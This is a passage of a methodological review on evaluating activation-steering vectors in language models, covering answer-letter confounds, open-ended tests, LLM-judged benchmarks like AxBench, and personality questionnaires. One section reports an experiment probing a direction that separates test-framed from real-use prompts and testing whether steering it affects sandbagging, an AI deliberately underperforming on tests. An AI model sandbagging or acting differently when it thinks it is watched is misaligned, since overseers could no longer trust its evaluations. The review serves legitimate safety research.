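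Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on 36 of these question sets with Llama 2. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets. They also looked for warning signs in the activations. Steering worked better when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for positive and negative answers formed separate groups along the steering vector.

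Both measures are easy to compute because they need only the data that went into the vector. For the same reason, they predict success on the original kind of question. If every positive answer began with the same stock phrase, that would also align the differences and separate the two groups, so a vector could pass both checks and still fail in free text. Braun (2025), in the longer master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes the failures to the method, arguing that adding one fixed vector is too simple an operation for traits that a model represents in a more complicated way.

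The exact prompt template used to build a steering vector seems to matter little to its test score, which counts against the idea that vectors score well only because their construction matches the test. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. Some had the answer letter attached, as in standard CAA. Others had no letter and used instructions to show or avoid the trait, or five examples, instead. No kind was clearly better, even though all the tests used one format. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling noise doesn't explain these differences, because with 200 to 500 examples, repeated draws for the same kind of prompt gave nearly identical vectors. All seven kinds used the same questions, so the experiment doesn't show what the vectors would do outside those questions.

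### Changing the prompt around the question

Tan and colleagues also tested their vectors under altered prompts. They either added a sentence such as "You believe you are being watched by humans" to the user's message or replaced the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) with it. In two of the four comparisons, they built the vector with a neutral prompt and tested it with a user message that encouraged or discouraged the trait. In the other two, they built it with a system prompt that encouraged or discouraged the trait and tested it with a user message that did the opposite.

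Vectors that worked under the original prompt usually kept working reasonably well under a changed one. Across the sets, the rank correlation between steerability under the two prompts was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. But average steerability was lower after the change, more so in Qwen, and for several traits the vectors were brittle. Rank correlation doesn't measure how much steerability was lost, because it would still be 1 if every set lost exactly half of its effect.

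For that, Tan and colleagues define relative steerability:

$$s_{\mathrm{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, D_B)}{s(v_B, D_B)}$$

Relative steerability divides the steerability of a vector built under prompt A and tested under prompt B by that of a vector built and tested under B. The share retained divides the same result by the gain originally reported under A. If every vector has a slope of 2 under A and 1 under B, the relative steerability is 1, because a vector built under B would do no better, but the share retained is 0.5. The share retained is the more useful figure for a reader who wants to know how much of a published gain to expect elsewhere.

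Relative steerability tended to be higher when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under the two prompts. The correlation between relative steerability and the difference in behaviour was weak in Llama (−0.26) and moderate in Qwen (−0.46). Tan and colleagues consider this a practical problem because people mostly want to steer models towards behaviour the models do not already show.

All of these tests kept the two lettered options. The changed prompts do test new phrasing, but the answer format and the scoring method stayed the same.

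### Moving the answer letters

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a given situation as taboo, normal or expected. They built steering vectors with A meaning taboo, B normal and C expected, then kept the vectors fixed while giving four models the same test questions with the letters reassigned. A vector meant to move answers from taboo to expected should now favour whichever letter stands for "expected", but would still favour C if it had encoded the letters instead.

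The table gives the average shift in log-likelihood between the two answers, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
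| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The last two rows are the cleanest test, because there every label has a new letter. In both, steering moved the model slightly away from the intended meaning. The vectors may still have pushed towards the meaning, since their push towards the old letters now works against it. Suppose the total effect is a push x towards the letter plus a push y towards the meaning. Averaged over these two rows, half of each push counts against the other, so x − y/2 is about 3.04 and y − x/2 is about −0.65. Solving gives roughly 3.6 for the letter and 1.2 for the meaning. Their sum of 4.8 is close to the 4.63 measured with the original letters, so the model fits fairly well. On this estimate, about three quarters of the original score came from the letters.

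Gao and colleagues then replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, and shuffled the order of the rows. The effect followed the corresponding label, so a vector favouring C also favoured Z and 3 wherever they appeared in the list. They traced the effect to the part of the vector lying in the directions that most affect the model's choice between option labels. This part made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length and produced 96.3% of the effect.

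Three things limit how far the result applies to ordinary CAA. First, Gao and colleagues kept the letter assignment fixed while building each vector. Tan and colleagues assigned letters at random, which should remove much of the pull towards a letter. Second, the effect appeared mainly in later layers. Gao and colleagues steered about three quarters of the way through each model, while layer 13 of Llama 2 is less than halfway. Third, the result varied between datasets. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the letters dominated overall but not in the Qwen model. On Social Chemistry 101, which concerns moral judgments, the meaning dominated. Gao and colleagues steered at middle layers in that test, which may explain some of the difference.

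*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a related result for vectors meant to make a model carry out a particular task. When the researchers kept the task but remapped its output labels, the unsteered models followed the new mapping. The steering effect did not reverse to match, and part of it stayed attached to the same literal label.

### Taking the options away

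Tan and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended text is what matters most in the end. They defend their two-option tests partly on the grounds that when a model starts its answer with a letter, the rest of the answer usually agrees with that letter. This agreement is reassuring, but it provides little evidence about answers that don't start with a letter.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) give an example using the Llama 2 vector for corrigibility in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. They asked the steered model to authorise a change to a more formal tone. When the prompt included the options "Yes, I authorize this change" and "No, I don't authorize this change", the model chose Yes. When the prompt left them out, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

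They argue that an evaluation should use open-ended contexts, take account of the model's probabilities, allow comparisons between behaviours and include an unsteered baseline. For their test, they took 50 open-ended prompts from Panickssery and colleagues and had GPT-4 write two continuations for each, one showing the behaviour and one not. They measured how steering changed the likelihood of each continuation. A good vector makes the continuation that shows the behaviour more likely and the other less likely. The figures below are for the quarter of continuations on which the unsteered model did worst, meaning the least likely of those that show the behaviour and the most likely of those that don't. The figures use a rescaled log-likelihood, and positive numbers are improvements in both columns.

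| Intervention | Rise for matching text | Fall for opposing text |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention, for truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CAA, against hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CAA, for corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CAA, for short-sightedness | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| CAA, for hallucination | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| CAA, for sycophancy | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Inference-time intervention, which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads, changed the likelihood of both kinds of text in the intended direction. The vector for short-sightedness made both kinds less likely, so its good figure in the second column does not reflect a preference. Pres and colleagues conclude that some interventions are less effective than earlier reports suggested. Their result for corrigibility is less favorable than that of Panickssery and colleagues, who found that the same kind of vector substantially raised GPT-4's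 ratings of free-text answers. Those ratings scored what the steered model wrote, whereas Pres and colleagues measured how likely the model was to produce text that GPT-4 had written. They list their use of GPT-4's text as a limitation of their method.

Reading only the generated text can also make steering look weaker than it is. In another of their examples, the model had to complete a sentence about whether a far-sighted person would take a new car now or wait for a better one. When steered towards short-sightedness, it still chose to wait. But steering had raised the probability of "immediate", which was not among the ten most likely words before, to 0.39. This matched the probability of "latter" (wait), so another random draw could have produced the opposite answer.

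*How Far Can You Steer?* reports a larger comparison. It tested its four models on 24 open-ended prompts per behaviour, with the steering settings kept fixed at those that had worked on two-option questions. Another model rated the answers from 0 to 4 without being told which were steered.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
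| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Refusal could be lowered but not raised, much as in the original Llama 2 experiment, where adding the vector left the free-text ratings unchanged. Hallucination rose slightly whichever way the researcher steered. Some steered answers from Llama 3.1 never ended, and the researcher dropped those prompts before the rating, so the table omits a failure that a two-option test cannot detect. No one checked the judge against human raters. Gao and colleagues did when they reran the published Llama 2 vectors, with people labeling 180 of 918 answers, and they too found that multiple-choice and free-text tests could lead to different conclusions.

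Steering can still work in free text. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2026) reports that steering effectively controlled the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries, but high strengths consistently produced repetition and false statements. Prompting alone gave weaker control but preserved quality, and combining prompting with moderate steering worked best.

A researcher who builds a vector from free text also has to decide where to read the activations, because there is no single answer letter. *Sweep Less, Steer More* considers three options: just before the answer begins, at its last token, and averaged over the whole answer. Each captures a different stage of the behaviour, so dropping the multiple-choice format adds a new choice that may affect the results.

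### New subjects, cues and writing tasks

*How Far Can You Steer?* used sycophancy questions on two subjects, language-processing research and politics. It built a separate vector for each subject and tested each vector on both. In nine cases with a clear gain on the vector's own subject, a median of 46.5% of that gain carried over to the other. The lettered format was the same throughout, so changing only the subject removed roughly half of the gain.

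The median covers very different cases. These are the reductions in sycophancy for Llama 3.1:

| Vector built on | Tested on research | Tested on politics |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.264 | 0.070 |
| Politics | 0.085 | 0.032 |

The research vector's gain on politics questions was 27% of its gain on research questions, while the politics vector's gain on research questions was 266% of its gain on politics questions. The research vector worked better on both subjects, and research questions were easier to steer with either vector, so both the source of the vector and the choice of test mattered. In a similar test on 150 two-option questions from TruthfulQA, hallucination vectors moved answers in the intended direction in seven of eight cases.

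*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* found a case where it hardly mattered which question set the vectors came from. The researchers added a cue pointing to a wrong answer to exam-style questions, such as a remark attributed to a Stanford professor, a line of metadata, a hint about the grading or an improper insider tip. They built vectors from reasoning that mentioned the cue and reasoning that did not, then measured how much more often steered models mentioned it. The effect was reliable only in the largest of three models, Gemma-3 12B. With the professor cue, mentions rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU (broad exam questions), 10 on BBH (reasoning puzzles) and 6 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

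The researchers then tested every vector in every setting, first across the four cues and then across the three datasets. A vector's performance in a new setting correlated strongly with the performance of that setting's own vector (0.87 across cues and 0.97 across datasets), but barely with its performance in the setting it came from (0.11 and 0.22). In Qwen-3.5 9B, even vectors from datasets where steering had no effect worked on GPQA.

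Some of that agreement is an artefact, because each pair of results shared the same test questions and unsteered answers. When the researchers computed the two results on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 and 0.75. Much of the fall comes from the smaller samples, and correcting for that brings both back to around 1, though the figure for cues is very uncertain. The result also depends on one judge model that nobody checked against people. Each vector used its own layer, so differences between layers may explain some of the differences between settings.

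If the pattern holds, these vectors have a relative steerability near 1, and matching the source to the test adds little to the score. The share of its gain that a vector keeps on another test would still vary greatly. A vector from MMLU gains 26 points on MMLU but would keep only about a quarter of that on GPQA, where steering gains only 6 points whichever set the vector comes from. A researcher who reported only the MMLU result would overstate how well the method works, even without any circularity, because MMLU responds well to steering.

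Style preferences transfer less evenly. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing traits, such as a formal tone, rhyme or the use of emojis, in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They derived the vectors from free-text answers to short questions like "What makes a good cup of coffee?". They chose each vector's layer and strength on five questions from the same pool, using the judge that had filtered the source answers. They then applied the vectors to longer tasks, writing summaries and emails from a document.

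Many traits came through much more weakly in the new tasks, especially in summaries. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that a strong style may be less natural there because summaries are normally impersonal. Headings and second-person narration transferred poorly in both models. A few traits came through more strongly. The style of a tweet was among the ten least effective traits on the short questions but became much stronger in the new tasks.

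It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the task, because the judge also changed, from one model scoring from 0 to 100 to another scoring from −2 to 2. A drop could reflect a stricter judge or mismatched scales. With only five tuning questions, luck could also have strongly affected the original scores, in which case the best traits would tend to score lower and the worst higher on any second test. The experiment is good evidence that scores from the source setting poorly predict scores on other writing tasks, but weaker evidence about why.

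### A layer that looked best on familiar framings

Choosing a layer by testing on the same kind of prompt that produced the direction can select the layer that generalises worst. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher looked for a direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that separates prompts presented as tests from prompts presented as real use. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in a short marker phrase. The researcher measured separation by AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

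On new questions with the familiar marker phrases, layer 24 reached about 0.99. On new phrases it fell to 0.635, about the level of simple baselines such as prompt length. Earlier layers did far better on the new phrases, with 0.910 at layer 8, 0.898 at layer 12 and 0.865 at layer 14. The direction at layer 24 apparently captured the particular wording of the marker phrases, a flaw that holding out only the questions would have missed, leading to the choice of layer 24.

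The researcher tested whether the direction causes sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, by steering a model that had been told to underperform on 300 multiple-choice questions. A rule fixed in advance moved the main test to layer 12 before any steering results were in. At that layer, going from the lowest to the highest steering strength changed accuracy by only 1.77 percentage points. This was below the preset minimum of 5 points and did not stand out from the effects of 24 random directions (p = 0.20). At layer 24, accuracy changed by 11.3 points, but in the wrong direction, and the change again did not stand out from the effects of random directions.

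Good detection on new wording was therefore not enough to make the direction useful for steering. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* reports a similar result. It chose its layers by how well a probe detected mentions of the cue, but across the four cues on GPQA, the probe's accuracy was unrelated to the effect of steering.

The null result at layer 12 is limited. It comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model following an instruction to underperform, and the steering was so weak that it barely changed the model's output on harmless prompts. Stronger steering might still have an effect, and the researcher planned to try it.

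## Steering benchmarks written and marked by language models

Free-text tests avoid the problem of answer letters, but they need someone to write the training examples and mark the answers. When a study covers hundreds of behaviours, researchers usually give both jobs to a language model. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did this to compare a dozen ways of controlling a model on 500 concepts at a time, and several later steering papers have adopted its scoring.

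### From a feature label to a score

The concepts in AxBench are descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. A feature is a direction in activation space, so someone has to describe what it represents. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. Wu and colleagues took 500 of these descriptions for each of two layers in each of two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Typical descriptions are "References to rental services and associated equipment" and "Biographical information about a person".

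Each concept has 144 training examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the 72 positive ones by working the concept into answers to ordinary instructions, even if that made them somewhat less coherent. The 72 negative ones are the Gemma model's answers to other instructions, with no mention of the concept in the prompt.

To test a method, the researchers take ten new instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a separate collection of user requests. The steered model answers each one at 14 steering strengths. The researchers use five of the instructions to choose the strength and the other five to calculate the reported score.

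GPT-4o-mini then marks each answer from 0 to 2 on three separate questions: whether the concept is present (c), whether the answer relates to the instruction (i), and whether it is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$O = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

or 0 if any of the three is 0.

Two marked answers from *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) show the effect. A model steered towards alcohol was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It replied "Bonsoir" and added a warning about drinking. It got 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so its overall score, the harmonic mean, was 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5, a little below the ordinary average of 1.67. A model steered towards China was asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, and described the sights of Beijing. It got 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 1 for fluency. The zero for instruction made its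 overall score 0, although the ordinary average would be 1.

This rule stops a method from winning by filling every answer with the concept. But one 0 given by mistake reduces an otherwise good answer's total to 0. The rule also makes averages hard to interpret, because an average of 0.165 could mean that 11% of answers scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0.

### The ranking

The table gives the average steering score over the four combinations of model and layer. The last column shows how well some of the methods detect a concept in text, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

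| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen on training data | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

For the prompting entry, GPT-4o-mini writes a short prompt telling Gemma to work the concept into its answers. LoRA fine-tunes the model with little compute by training small matrices added to its weights, while LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to steer with it. Difference in means is the averaging method used to make most of the steering vectors discussed so far.

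Prompting's lead comes mainly from the larger model, where it scored about 1.07. On the smaller model, LoReFT matched it. The linear probe is another method that detects well but can steer almost nothing.

### What AxBench holds out and what it shares

The test instructions are new and come from a different source than the training instructions. The best of 14 strengths is chosen on one half of them and scored on the other, so a lucky choice does not inflate the result. Wu and colleagues tuned their training settings on ten concepts that also appear among the 500, but that is too few to matter much.

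The same concept description appears in the prompt that produces the positive examples, in the request for a steering prompt, and in the judge's instructions. That is reasonable if the claim is that a method can put a described topic into a text. It is less fair to sparse autoencoders, because their features are not built from the descriptions. Each description is a language model's guess at what a feature represents, and if the guess is wrong, the feature can steer strongly towards something else and still score 0. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions often miss abstract concepts and that the low scores partly reflect this. Choosing features with the training data instead of by their descriptions raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

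GPT-4o-mini also both writes the positive examples and marks the outputs. Gemma writes the negative examples, so the two sets differ in style as well as in the concept. A difference-in-means vector will therefore contain some of this difference in style, and adding it may make Gemma write a little more like its judge.

The detection test partly guards against this. It includes hard negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini uses a related word in an unrelated sense, so authorship alone cannot separate the two classes. But a classifier that only counts words, without using the model's activations, still scored 0.914, far above the plain sparse autoencoder and about equal to the version with selected features. Some of those words legitimately indicate the concept, but Wu and colleagues note that this baseline also uses statistical biases in text written by language models.

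### How much shared authorship could add

Li and colleagues' preference-leakage experiments provide the closest measurement. The 23.6% bias for GPT-4o and Gemini fell to 8.9% when the judges were different models from the same series as the models that wrote the training answers, and to 2.8% when the judges came from older series by the same companies.

The bias also depended on the training method. It was only 5.2% when the students learned from the author model's choices between pairs of answers rather than from the author model's own answers, and −2.7% when they merely saw four of those answers in their prompt. Li and colleagues also had another model rewrite the students' answers before marking. Removing stylistic cues cut the bias for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' work when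 asked, so they cannot be relied on to flag a conflict of interest.

In AxBench, the fine-tuning methods and ReFT-r1 train on text from GPT-4o-mini, whereas prompting only places such text in the prompt. Leakage should therefore favor fine-tuning over prompting, but prompting ranks higher. Leakage is more likely to have inflated LoRA's lead over sparse autoencoders, though cutting LoRA's score of 0.615 by a quarter would still leave 0.46, almost three times the autoencoder's score. This is only a rough guide, since Li and colleagues used judges to pick the better of two answers, while AxBench uses its judge to answer three narrow questions.

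*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used different models as writer and judge. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote both sides of each training pair, in answer to the same instruction, and GPT-4o-mini remained the judge. Some newer steering methods then beat prompting on AxBench's overall score. Because the study changed the steering methods as well as the model that wrote the training pairs, we cannot tell how much the new writer contributed. Part of the earlier ranking held for methods that appear in both studies. In the 2B model, prompting raised the concept score more than ReFT-r1 did, and ReFT-r1 raised it more than difference in means did.

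Yang and colleagues also measured eleven kinds of side effect, including losses in fluency, mathematics and safety. Any steering method that achieved a higher concept score than prompting also did more damage on average. One of the strongest methods, A-PSR, raised the concept score by 1.30 points in the 9B model but worsened the other measures by an average of 12% of their range.

They then chose each method's strength on prompts with English instructions and tested it on prompts with Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. The table shows changes from the unsteered 2B model, and the share retained is calculated from the overall score.

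| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Difference in means lost more than half of its overall gain, although its concept gain did not change, because its answers followed the instruction less closely and became less fluent, which lowered the harmonic mean. FLAS, which uses one network to generate interventions for many concepts, lost more than half of its concept gain. Choosing the strength on the same English prompts that supply the denominator may make the retained shares slightly too low. The concept descriptions, the rubric and the judge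 were the same in every language.

### Sparse autoencoders with labels from people

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that AxBench had tested the labels more than the features. They replaced the machine-written descriptions with tags from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts with words such as "baseball". They measured how often each feature was active in each post and found the tag it predicted best. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, dropped features with little apparent influence on the model's output, and took the 50 best matches.

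With these labels, features from several forums steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, which had scored about 0.6. Prompting still had a higher overall score, but most of the gap closed on the concept score alone. No language model had written the texts or tags used to match features, so leakage from a shared author cannot explain the improvement.

The comparison with LoRA is imperfect because the LoRA figure comes from Wu and colleagues' original concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not retrain LoRA on the new tags. Prompting also improved with the tags, possibly because they are simpler, and LoRA might have too. The selection also changes the claim, since AxBench measured how well a sample of labelled features steers, while the reply measured how well the best-matched features steer. Someone who needs a particular concept may find no feature that matches it well.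 Still, the selected features steered better than random ones even with their old Neuronpedia labels, so simpler wording does not fully explain the improvement.

The tuning was partly circular. Jørgensen and Hansen repeatedly adjusted the matching rule and the minimum number of posts based on AxBench's concept scores. They did this only at layer 32 and on seven forums, not at layer 17 or on the forums about chemistry, cooking, computer science and politics.

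The results were mostly similar beyond the seven forums and layer 32, which suggests that the tuned values did not merely fit accidents of that setting. The four new forums at layer 17 are the cleanest test because both the tags and the layer are new. To guard against overfitting the steering strength, it was repeatedly chosen for each feature on 15 answers and scored on the remaining five. None of these checks protects against a flaw in the rubric or a preference of the judge, because both were the same during tuning and testing. They also provide little evidence about other models, and the pipeline did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

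The judge's visible mistakes lowered the features' scores. When a model steered towards cavalry explained that "The horse is ready to eat" means the animal is hungry, the judge gave it 0 for concept. When the concept was Spain, it also gave 0 to an answer containing a Spanish comment. In a small trial, Danish students tended to give somewhat higher marks than GPT-4o-mini on some of the scores, but the trial found no clear bias towards one steering method.

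### Whether judges notice a change in meaning

Most research on judges tests whether irrelevant changes, such as longer answers or different formatting, alter the verdict. A judge that gave every answer the same mark would pass all such tests. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both invariance, the share of verdicts that stay the same when the meaning does, and sensitivity, the share that change when the meaning changes.

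The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits widened the claim's scope, for instance from one river basin to all basins. Others strengthened the claim, such as by deleting "may". Control edits changed only the format, register or order of clauses.

Chen and colleagues used three different families of models to write the edits, check them mechanically and do the judging. Three people also decided whether each edit made the claim go further, without knowing which sentence had been edited. They labelled 478 pairs, and the final test used only those where the majority agreed with the intended effect, 246 with a changed meaning and 96 controls. The human check mattered because many controls meant to add harmless padding contained phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new.

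Seven judges averaged 0.945 for invariance and 0.319 for sensitivity. The most sensitive, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.561, missing about 44% of real changes. These figures do not apply directly to AxBench, because its judge was not among the seven and its main question, whether a topic appears in a text, is usually easier. They are more relevant to traits such as honesty or overconfidence, where a single word can determine the correct score.

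The study also shows why a judge's agreement with existing labels can be poor evidence of its accuracy. In some datasets, the labels record how a text was produced rather than how a reader judged it. A program that saw only surface features, such as length and punctuation, picked the preferred text in 99.6% of pairs from one such dataset. On four widely used preference datasets, it picked the preferred text in 55–67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. AxBench's detection labels also record how a text was produced, since a text counts as positive because its author was instructed to include the concept. Chen and colleagues have not yet measured how much such labels overstate a judge's accuracy, which would require another round of human labelling.

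### What a second judge can rule out

A second judge from an unrelated model family can reveal a preference specific to the first. If GPT-4o-mini ranks LoRA above difference in means and another company's model reverses the order, at least one of the rankings depends on the judge. If the two judges agree, the ranking is unlikely to come from a quirk of GPT-4o-mini, but it could still come from a bias both judges share, as the score model for judge bias implies.

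Changing the judge also leaves the scoring questions unchanged. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses a Qwen model as judge but keeps AxBench's wording for the concept score, so the new judge's scores are likely to miss anything that wording doesn't cover. *MAxBench* (2026) also switched to a Qwen judge, but added a measure of diversity to AxBench's three scores. Without that measure, a model steered towards animals could write about dogs in every answer and get full marks, however many judges were used.

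Human marks provide a more independent check. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), another steering benchmark, compared its judge's concept scores with human scores on 432 answers and found a correlation of 0.87. Agreement was higher for narrowly defined behaviours (0.95) than for the broadest ones (0.83). But the correlation pools answers from all the methods, so it could be high even if the judge slightly favoured one. Detecting this bias would require comparing human and machine marks separately for each method.

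In Chen and colleagues' results, all seven judges, each from a different developer, detected a widened scope more often than a strengthened claim, with average rates of 0.383 and 0.262. The human readers agreed about equally well on both kinds of edit. Adding more judges and comparing them with one another would not have exposed the weakness on strengthened claims, because all seven shared it.

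## Personality steering scored by questionnaire

In personality steering experiments, the same questionnaire statements often define the trait, supply the examples used to build the intervention, and produce the score. The questionnaire can still look like an outside test, because psychologists have checked such questionnaires on people for decades. It also seems to avoid the problem of biased judges, because the model rates itself by picking a number and no second model has to read its answer.

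Most of this research uses the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers measure them with an inventory, a list of short statements that people rate on a Likert scale, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A trait's score is the average rating of its statements.

### From one item to a vector and a score

The IPIP-50, a free 50-item personality inventory, includes the extraversion item "I am the life of the party." A researcher can build a steering vector by asking the model whether it agrees with many such statements, recording the activations for "Yes" and for "No" on each, and averaging the differences. To test the vector, the researcher rewrites the item as "You are the life of the party" and asks the model to rate how accurately the statement describes it, from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate").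 If steering moves the answer from 3 to 5, measured extraversion on this item rises by two points.

The wording and the number of options differ, but both steps concern agreement with a sentence about parties. A vector that only made the model endorse descriptions of sociable people would get a perfect score, even if the model's conversation did not change.

Personality inventories can prevent a model from scoring high just by agreeing with every item. Half of the ten IPIP-50 extraversion items are reverse-keyed, such as "I don't talk a lot", so agreeing with them lowers the score. A model that answered 5 to every item would be scored as five 5s and five 1s, an average of 3. However, a model that recognises which statements describe an extravert can still score high.

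Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, built two kinds of mean-difference vector from the same statements. One used the model's "Yes" or "No" to each statement, and the other used the statement itself as the model's answer to "Tell me about yourself". They compared these with four other kinds of vector in 14 models and counted how often each had the strongest effect, with ties counting as wins. The yes/no vectors won 28.6% of the time on an inventory but only 1.2% of the time in open-ended answers. The self-description vectors won 47.3% of the time on the inventory and 89.5% in open-ended answers. We would expect this pattern if the yes/no vectors mostly captured how to answer a questionnaire. But the open-ended comparison used a classifier trained on the same statements, which may favour vectors that make a model write like them.

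### Inventory, situation and essay

In a broader comparison, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, tested prompting, fine-tuning and steering vectors on three measures of personality:

- **Self-report inventory.** The model rates statements about itself on a five-point scale.
- **Situational judgement.** The model writes what it would do in a situation, such as seeing a colleague alone at a party, and GPT-4o rates the trait from 1 to 5.
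- **Linguistic profile.** The model writes an essay, and a classifier trained on essays by people estimates the trait from its language.

The personality interventions came from yes/no agreement with statements, a format close to the inventory's. For extraversion, the fine-tuned models did well on the inventory but worse on the situational questions and essays. On those two measures, vectors added to a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt. Prompting with example statements separated high from low extraversion most widely, but almost every situational answer then scored 5 out of 5, so the prompt somewhat exaggerated the trait.

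Banayeeanzade and colleagues plot these personality results without giving exact scores. Their account of fine-tuning is also inconsistent, because an appendix describes fine-tuning as notably weak on extraversion and agreeableness on the inventory. The drop from inventory to behaviour is plausible, but this experiment alone does not establish it.

The paper does give figures for emotions. Llama-3.1-8B was asked to pick its current emotion from a list, and GPT-4o labeled the emotion in Llama's free text.

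| Method | Correct emotion picked from list | Correct emotion in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples, high intensity | 100.0% | 87.3% |
| Vector in two middle layers | 98.6% | 74.5% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 46.7% | 73.5% |
| Vector in all layers | 1.7% | 72.7% |

The last three methods performed about equally well in free text, but their self-report scores ranged from 1.7% to 98.6%. So a questionnaire can understate an intervention's effect as well as overstate it.

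The text used to build the vector explains part of this spread. The vector in the two middle layers came from prompts that began with a sentence such as "Pretend that you are a human experiencing fear right now". When the researchers left that sentence out, the self-report score fell from 98.6% to 5.7%, and the free-text score, which came from a different judge here, fell from 73.2% to 45.5%. The sentence names the emotion, and the self-report test consists of picking that name from a list, so the shared word probably explains much of the vector's near-perfect score.

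### A failed intervention or an invalid test

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B fill in the IPIP-50 personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and briefly explain each answer. They used the explanations as character descriptions in new prompts, recorded the model's activations, and fitted a direction for each trait that predicted its score. The descriptions and the scores therefore came from the same questionnaire.

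To test the extraversion direction, the researchers asked the steered model to choose the five statements that fitted it best from a list of ten. They count five of the ten as items from the original inventory, but six of the statements they print appear in it. Increasing the strength of the most reliable vector steadily moved the model's choices from introverted to extraverted statements. When the prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect on the choices. In open-ended answers, its effect was barely visible even without such a description.

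Frising and Balcells offer several explanations. Personality may show only faintly in answers to hypothetical scenarios, which would make a real effect hard to detect. The scenario, such as calming an unhappy customer, may override the steering, as the character description did. Or a trait averaged over many items and characters may not correspond to any single direction in the model.

The intervention has failed if the vector changes which statements the model chooses but not how it converses. If the open-ended test could not detect extraversion even in a very extraverted model, however, the test is invalid for this purpose. One of its prompts was "What are the primary colors?", which gives a model little opportunity to show extraversion.

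A positive control can distinguish the two possibilities. The researcher makes the same model extraverted using a method known to work, such as an explicit prompt, and checks whether the test detects the change. If the test responds to the prompt but not to the vector, the vector failed. If it responds to neither, the result is not evidence about the vector. Frising and Balcells judged the open-ended answers by reading them and report no such control, so either possibility could explain their result.

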